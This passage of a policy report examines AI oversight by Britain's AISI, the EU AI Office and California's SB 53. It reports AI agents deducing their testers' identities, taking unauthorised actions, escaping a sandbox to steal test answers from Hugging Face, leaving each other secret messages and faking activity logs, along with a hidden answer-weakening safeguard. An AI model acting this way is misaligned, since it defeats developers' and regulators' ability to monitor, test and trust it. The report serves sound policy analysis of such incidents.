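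More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Realism can also make tests more dangerous. After AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during an AISI test in the summer of 2026, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

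### The Mythos 5.1 decision

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first letting AISI test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release testing. The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

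Anthropic did not explain its decision, but a likely reason emerged three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, either US agencies had already tested GPT-6 Astra when AISI did, or OpenAI had not followed the policy.

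Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. Anthropic and OpenAI each released another model during that time, and by the end of it American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious", but the article itself suggested waiting to see whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI did get that model, Mythos 5.2, which makes a permanent exclusion look less likely.

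If AISI waited for US agencies to finish, and they used all 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI could start its tests only on the day that trusted partners got the model. The delay would also hurt Americans, since AISI's findings have led developers to fix weaknesses in products that Americans use.

### Should AISI have a basis in law?

No Act of Parliament sets out AISI's duties or companies' obligations to it. An Act putting the institute on a statutory footing could protect its existence and duties from changes of government, give it power to demand models from developers, or do both.

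Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election the government had not introduced a bill, and a LabourList opinion article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposed making AISI the regulator. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law, an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for AISI, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. OpenAI also wants the institute to play a central part in any new system. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the 10 Downing Street announcement that followed Burnham's committee appearance, he was still only asking companies to be transparent and to work with AISI.

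The main argument for legal powers is that developers can refuse a voluntary test when it is most needed. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". A company that suspects its model will do badly has the most to gain from refusing the test or handing the model over too late for a proper one.

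A law could also protect AISI from its own government. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing simply by instructing it not to, and British ministers could probably do the same to AISI. An Act requiring the institute to publish summaries would make that harder.

A legal duty to report to Parliament would also benefit MPs, by giving them more than a right to complain when AISI is slow to respond. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director in September 2026 (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee needed the evidence for an inquiry into AI and work.

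The strongest argument against legal powers is that they might not work on American companies. Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, so a law covering models sold in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader law could have left Anthropic with a British order to hand over the model and an American request to withhold it. Anthropic would probably have sided with Washington, which had forced it to switch off two models in June.

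Legal powers could also damage AISI's current cooperation with developers. Developers help its red team because they get a list of weaknesses to fix. If the same list could lead to a fine, their lawyers would want to see every message first. Enforcement would also take up time, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider AISI's most important asset.

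Britain could avoid much of this by separating the two jobs, as the human rights committee's proposal would allow. AISI would keep testing models, with a legal duty to publish and to answer to Parliament, and the new oversight body could demand access. That power would help if a company refused to submit a model it sold in Britain, but it would do little if the White House wanted to keep a model in the United States.

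Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that AISI turn Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard and help set the requirements for British firms that test AI in power grids and other vital systems. They also want AISI to study how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Britain could do most of this without American permission, but it would still need early access to find out before attackers do what the next model like Mythos is capable of.

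## The EU AI Act and the European AI Office

The European Union has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer hand over documents, open a model to testing or fix a danger, and can order a model off the European market. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, uses these powers over general-purpose models. It has had them only since 2 August 2026, and three months later it was still sending out questions.

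### From proposal to enforcement

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it wanted to regulate AI by use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because they can do both jobs and thousands of others. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he works with, pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. National governments began to discuss separate rules for such models in November 2021 and agreed on some duties in December 2022. The European Parliament proposed stricter duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators combined the two versions in December 2023.

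The table sets the main steps beside the leading models of the time. The legislative dates up to 2024 come from europeansources.info.

| Date | Step | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| December 2022 | Governments agree on duties for general-purpose AI | ChatGPT, then a week old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final rules | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 followed in September |
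| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI's o3; GPT-5 followed five days later |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra followed a month later |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk uses begin | Unknown |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the first day on which the Commission could fine a model's developer.

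The last row concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these rules to one of two dates, depending on the type of system. Legislators explain in the law's text that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponement doesn't change frontier developers' obligations to the AI Office, but it allows employers to use these developers' models to sort job applications for another year without following the Act's main rules on the subject.

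### What a developer owes the AI Office

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties.

The Act is stricter about models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The developer of such a model has extra duties at several points:

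- It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
- It must evaluate the model before first putting it on the market, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024).
- It must keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

Notification can come months before release, because a developer plans the computing power for a large training run in advance and may already know that the model will cross the threshold. The notification only has to contain evidence that the model meets the condition, so the AI Office learns that a large model is coming but very little about what it will be able to do. According to the European Commission's official text of *Article 52*, the developer can add arguments that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, which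 the Commission then accepts or rejects.

That information comes mostly through the Code of Practice, a July 2025 document that sets out how developers can meet their duties. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a model report before release. The report describes the model, the risks the developer found, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It resembles a system card, but the AI Office can demand more information.

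Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but can choose another way of showing that it does. This leaves some duties unclear. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside testers, but Steptoe reads it as letting a company do the testing itself.

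Even a full model report leaves important judgements with the developer. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public list of such choices, so that each developer would have to state which ones it made.

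### Why training compute is a fragile threshold

The threshold counts the computation used to train a model, but not the computation the model uses afterwards. This matters more now that models such as o1 use extra computation while answering, which has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software and science, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Two rules of thumb show the size of the gap:

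training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

answering operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens produced

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the threshold. A short answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Working through 100 million tokens, the most AISI allows for one attempt at its simulated networks, would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 100,000 times as many. The model might then manage tasks that it would fail with a short answer, but its total under the Act would still be 9 × 10²⁴.

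A developer could therefore sell a smaller model that does a lot of computation before answering, without ever having to notify the Commission. Such models can compete with much larger ones, as o1-mini showed.

The largest developers are unlikely to escape the Act this way, since their best models still need enormous training runs. But once every frontier model is above the threshold, the AI Office can't use it to decide which one to examine first. As chips get cheaper, more and more ordinary models will also cross the threshold, adding to the files the Office has to read.

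Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. The Commission can also update these criteria without a new law. This is only a partial remedy, because someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it.

### About 40 people

The job of noticing falls mainly to A3, a unit of the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that A3 had 38 of the Office's 145 staff. Other counts from that summer and autumn range from 36 to about 40. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has about 100 employees.

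The unit has had trouble hiring. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, including during the drafting of the Code and the first months of the new duties. According to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, the Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms and has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

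The Act also sets up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel warns the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk even if its training was below the threshold. The Commission didn't appoint the members until June 2026, so nobody could send such a warning during the first ten months that developers had duties under the Act. The panel had just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a secure channel through which developers' employees can report violations.

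The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, and the Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI thinks that until then the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That seems right, since a unit of this size can't follow every company that crosses the threshold.

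### From a question to a ban

The AI Office can increase the pressure on a developer in steps:

1. It starts with informal talks about compliance, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".
2. It sends a formal request for documents and information.
3. If the answers aren't enough, it demands access to the model and tests it, with outside experts if necessary.
4. It requires the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
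5. It imposes a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines for developers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Press reports often get this limit wrong. The Indian Express gives a maximum of 7% of annual revenue, which would be €1.4 billion for the same company, but that figure applies to uses of AI that the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

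None of this requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A case that goes through all five steps will probably take longer than most models stay current. But the duties belong to the company, so the Commission can fine it for a model that is no longer on sale. A recall order would be useless against an open-weight model.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies had to account for missing summaries of their training data.

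The Office still depends on others for access to models. After the American export controls of June, the EU had to wait months to test Mythos, and an official admitted to AFP that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing the most advanced models, but these would not help if the US government blocked a model's export.

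Developers could also respond to strict rules by keeping models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by the research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Data protection law seems to have been the main reason, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody could enforce the Act's rules on these models at the time.

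Politics may limit the Commission more than the law does. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Any large fine under the AI Act would probably fall on an American company too.

### The Hugging Face breach

A few days before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a closed test environment. The Next Web reported that the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, to look for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Within days, Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity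 tests, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Act may not apply to such an event. According to Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exemption suits research whose failures harm nobody outside the laboratory, but it fits badly when a model being tested can break into another company. The Act also requires developers to attack their own models before release, and these models got out during such testing.

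Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

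The Commission has some support in the text. The duty to notify can begin before a model is finished, so legislators clearly meant part of the law to apply before release. The treatment of internal use also supports the Commission. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market once its developer uses it in its own system. There is an exception for purely internal use, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. Whether this applies to a model that is only being tested is much less certain.

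The Commission may also have been lucky that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 9 July. If the breach came after that, the exemption for unreleased models wouldn't cover Sol, though it might still cover the other model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Act is weakest in the most worrying case, an escape by a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

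Regnier's condition about the internal market is also difficult to apply, because the Commission has to know whether an incident affected Europe. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least seven more models between the two sets of questions.

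Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams at AI developers, much like the permanent inspectors Barnett suggests. Inspectors could see an escape as it happened. But American companies would have to let them in, and the AI Office has few people to send.

### Can the Act keep up?

Uuk argues that EU legislators saw the problem early and changed the draft AI Act while they were still negotiating it, contrary to the familiar story that ChatGPT caught them unprepared and proved that regulators always lag behind new products. In his account, they then left the details to the Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand people and organisations helped to write. His organisation lobbied for these rules, so he has a stake in their success, but much of what developers must do can indeed change without a new statute.

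Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, is disappointed with how the Commission has carried out the law. "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later," he told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Indian Express. The record supports his criticism on the scientific panel and on the staffing of the safety unit. It also shows the limits of Uuk's defence, because a law that relies on regular updates needs more experts than one with fixed rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving technology.

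Gardhouse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the Act treats a model as a product with clear boundaries when it comes into use, fairly stable risks afterwards and an identifiable person responsible for each stage. But an AI agent can act for long periods with little supervision, using tools its developer may not have foreseen. They find the Code much better than the Act on misuse and cybersecurity, which supports Uuk's view that the flexible parts of the system work best.

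The Code can change what developers must test and report, but changing when the law starts to apply to a model requires an amendment. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, which is quick for the EU. At the pace of autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would release about 40 models in eight months. Legislators adopted the Omnibus on 8 July, before the Hugging Face breach became known.

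Some members of the European Parliament now want to add liability rules, after the EU shelved an earlier plan to make it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Such rules could let a hacked company claim damages even if the model was not on sale and the AI Office had not known about it beforehand.

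## California's disclosure law for frontier models

California relies on disclosure under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A developer has to publish a safety report by the day it releases a model, so information should come with each release without anyone having to ask. Unlike the European Commission, the state can't demand access to a model or order a recall.

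California's disclosure law, SB 53, is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. He then set up a group of experts to advise on the issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote the milder SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

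### What developers must disclose

The law applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any later training counts towards the total, so a refined version of a covered model is also covered. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

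| What a large developer must produce | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
| A transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | At or before deployment | Everyone |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State officials |
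| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials |

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a virus, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

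The transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it, so a restricted release also needs a report. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model is exempt. The exemption would cover Anthropic partners that were mainly testing Claude Mythos Preview before its system card appeared, but it is less clear whether it would cover partners already using the model to find flaws in their own software.

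The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new report, since the law only requires it to explain in its framework how it decides. In May, Britain's AISI tested a stronger version of Mythos Preview that was still called by that name. This version would have needed a new report only if it met Anthropic's own criteria.

Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents may take their concerns to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Other staff have only the general protections of state labour law.

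The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, much less than the EU can impose in fines. Violations include breaking the developer's own framework and making misleading statements about risk.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but it can't change them itself. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the first part of the law to cause trouble.

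New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in final form in March 2026, closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but that the act does not protect whistleblowers. The act's main advantage is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, partly funded by large developers. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write detailed rules, so New York may be able to adapt some requirements without a new statute. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides such state laws first.

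### The breach that California's law missed

In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face. At a hearing on the breach on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

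KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the exclusion may not apply, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did little financial damage.

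Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation published in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This behavior looks much more like deceiving the developer than anything the public knew about when Snow spoke.

Arnold and Llerena point out that SB 53 has the order backwards, because officials get the details of an incident only if it shows increased risk, and they often can't tell whether it does until they have the details. Illinois and New York use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline will apply to the same narrow set of events.

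A mandatory report might have added little in this case. It needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents' recorded actions ran from 9 to 13 July. If OpenAI discovered the breach no earlier than 9 July, its report would have been due on 24 July at the earliest, and it had already told the public on 21 July.

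OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. According to the same article, the state alleges that by mid-November the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control during testing but had told investigators of more than 80. A wider definition would have made the most difference for the incidents not made public, because the state had no public account of them to use instead.

### What the state could check in the first year

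In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a review of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which governments can use to write better rules later. The review calls this a critical first step, but finds that California needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller reports of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. After ten months, some basic choices were still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

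The public can't judge the confidential part of the system, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027. Some legislators apparently know little more than the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

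SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a model, so Singer and colleagues are generous when they write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Such "fire-alarm" oversight, which relies on others to raise concerns, works badly for dangers that nobody outside the company can see.

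The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents, and he did so after the breach. His office complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and would keep sharing information with his office.

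Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he accuses the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its tests and of creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim. Both rest on general law that doesn't mention AI, which supports Bennett Moses's point that a new technology doesn't always need a new rule. But Bonta sued four months after the breach, when OpenAI had already released four GPT-6 models.

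California is also short of people who could read technical evidence. Reports go through a portal run by the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which ordinarily helps public bodies defend their computers. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). One of the Carnegie review's writers has since joined Cal OES, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to the review has gone to OpenAI. The state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees, and it can't match their pay.

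California could ask the federal government for help, since Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources or expertise to handle threats to national security. SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government. It doesn't list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share, although those summaries are the most likely to describe a dangerous model before its release.

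### What a system card can tell an official

Most of what the law makes public appears in system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards, noted in his blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card followed very similar ones for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

An official reading it could have answered some important questions, but would have had to take several of the answers on trust.

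| Question | Answer in the card | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same model? | Yes, with different filters | No, because the trained parameters are secret |
| What happens when a filter stops a question about hacking or biology? | An older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead | Yes, by asking such questions |
| Does Anthropic weaken any answers without telling the user? | Yes, for some work on building rival models, in about 0.03% of traffic | Hardly, because users get no notice and only Anthropic sees all the traffic |
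| Did outside testers find weaknesses? | Yes, including several found by AISI | Partly, because AISI keeps some of its results private |

A card also leaves out anything that happens after the developer writes it. After Fable 5 launched, Amazon's researchers reported a way past its filters, and Anthropic trained a new filter later in June. An official who relied on the original card would have known about neither. SB 53 requires a new report only for a substantially modified model, and a developer could reasonably argue that a new filter isn't a substantial modification.

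The law also leaves gaps that developers can choose whether to fill. They must disclose in the card how far outside evaluators were involved, but not what the evaluators found. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that it doesn't prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. Two companies can therefore run different tests for the same danger and both report acceptable results, and an official would have no way to compare them.

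### How long the reading takes

The time needed to read a month of system cards is easy to estimate:

hours = cards × pages per card × minutes per page / 60

The table is based on the autumn's rate of about five models a month and counts one card per model, which slightly overstates the number of cards because some models share one. Reading a page of 375 words at 250 words a minute takes 1.5 minutes. Checking the figures and comparing them with the previous card might take five. Most cards are probably shorter than Fable 5's, so the first row uses 100 pages.

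| Case | Cards | Pages each | Minutes per page | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average month, shorter cards, quick reading | 5 | 100 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Average month, cards as long as Fable 5's, quick reading | 5 | 319 | 1.5 | 40 |
| The same, careful reading | 5 | 319 | 5 | 133 |
| 21 to 30 September 2026, careful reading | 7 | 319 | 5 | 186 |

Careful reading would take most of one person's working time in an average month, and it would have taken three people in the last ten days of September. A state legislator can't do this alongside other work, and few citizens would try, but a government office could easily afford the staff. Experienced readers save time by skipping what hasn't changed, as Mowshowitz did with parts of the Fable 5 card, but they risk missing a small change in a familiar passage.

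### Expert readers and everyone else

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it is enough for a few experts to read system cards and raise the alarm. This worked with Fable 5, whose card disclosed a hidden safeguard that would make the model less useful to some people developing rival models. Readers found the passage and protested, and within 48 hours Anthropic apologised and promised to notify users whenever the safeguard acted. Mowshowitz praised the reversal but complained that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in the card.

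Outsiders have also used a developer's documents to look for breaches of the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had compared OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's own framework. The framework called for special safeguards against a model going rogue if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

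The group needed only public documents to make its case, so the state could have done the same work. But the group couldn't settle the dispute, because only the attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53. The case also shows that fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of precise ones are easier to catch.

Critics say that disclosure leaves oversight to people who can't do it. They are right about the public, since a hospital manager can't work out from 319 pages whether a new model threatens the hospital's computers, and relies on specialists or journalists to explain it. The specialists are often volunteers or small non-profits, and they can't make a company answer them. In the Fable 5 case, many of the people who objected were customers, whom Anthropic had commercial reasons to please. People who might be harmed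 by a model but don't pay for it don't have that influence.

Expert readers also can't find what a company hasn't written down. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so it didn't need a model card. The law would work better if California paid its own readers and gave them the power to question companies, since reading the disclosures costs relatively little.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

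The breach persuaded some of the law's former critics to support it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a public register of them. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

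In November, a state report prepared with four outside experts went much further. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the report's main recommendations would require developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours, broaden the definition of such incidents, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They would also let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

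The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because under the old definition even a 48-hour deadline would not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. The shutdown power would not extend to copies of an open-weight model.

The report's proposals would also make outside checks compulsory. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would test models throughout development and give the state their unredacted findings. That would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because officials would no longer depend on the developer's own account. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass these proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

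Auditors can also have conflicts of interest if the companies they examine choose them. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to get more work. The report suggests that state officials could assign the auditors instead.

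## Independent evaluators and international expert reports

METR, the non-profit where Saurous works, takes no payment from the AI companies whose models it tests. Governments rely on METR, which says on its website that it belongs to a NIST consortium and California's cybersecurity task force, works with Britain's AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. When METR can't measure a model, officials in several countries lose the same evidence.

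### What a time horizon measures

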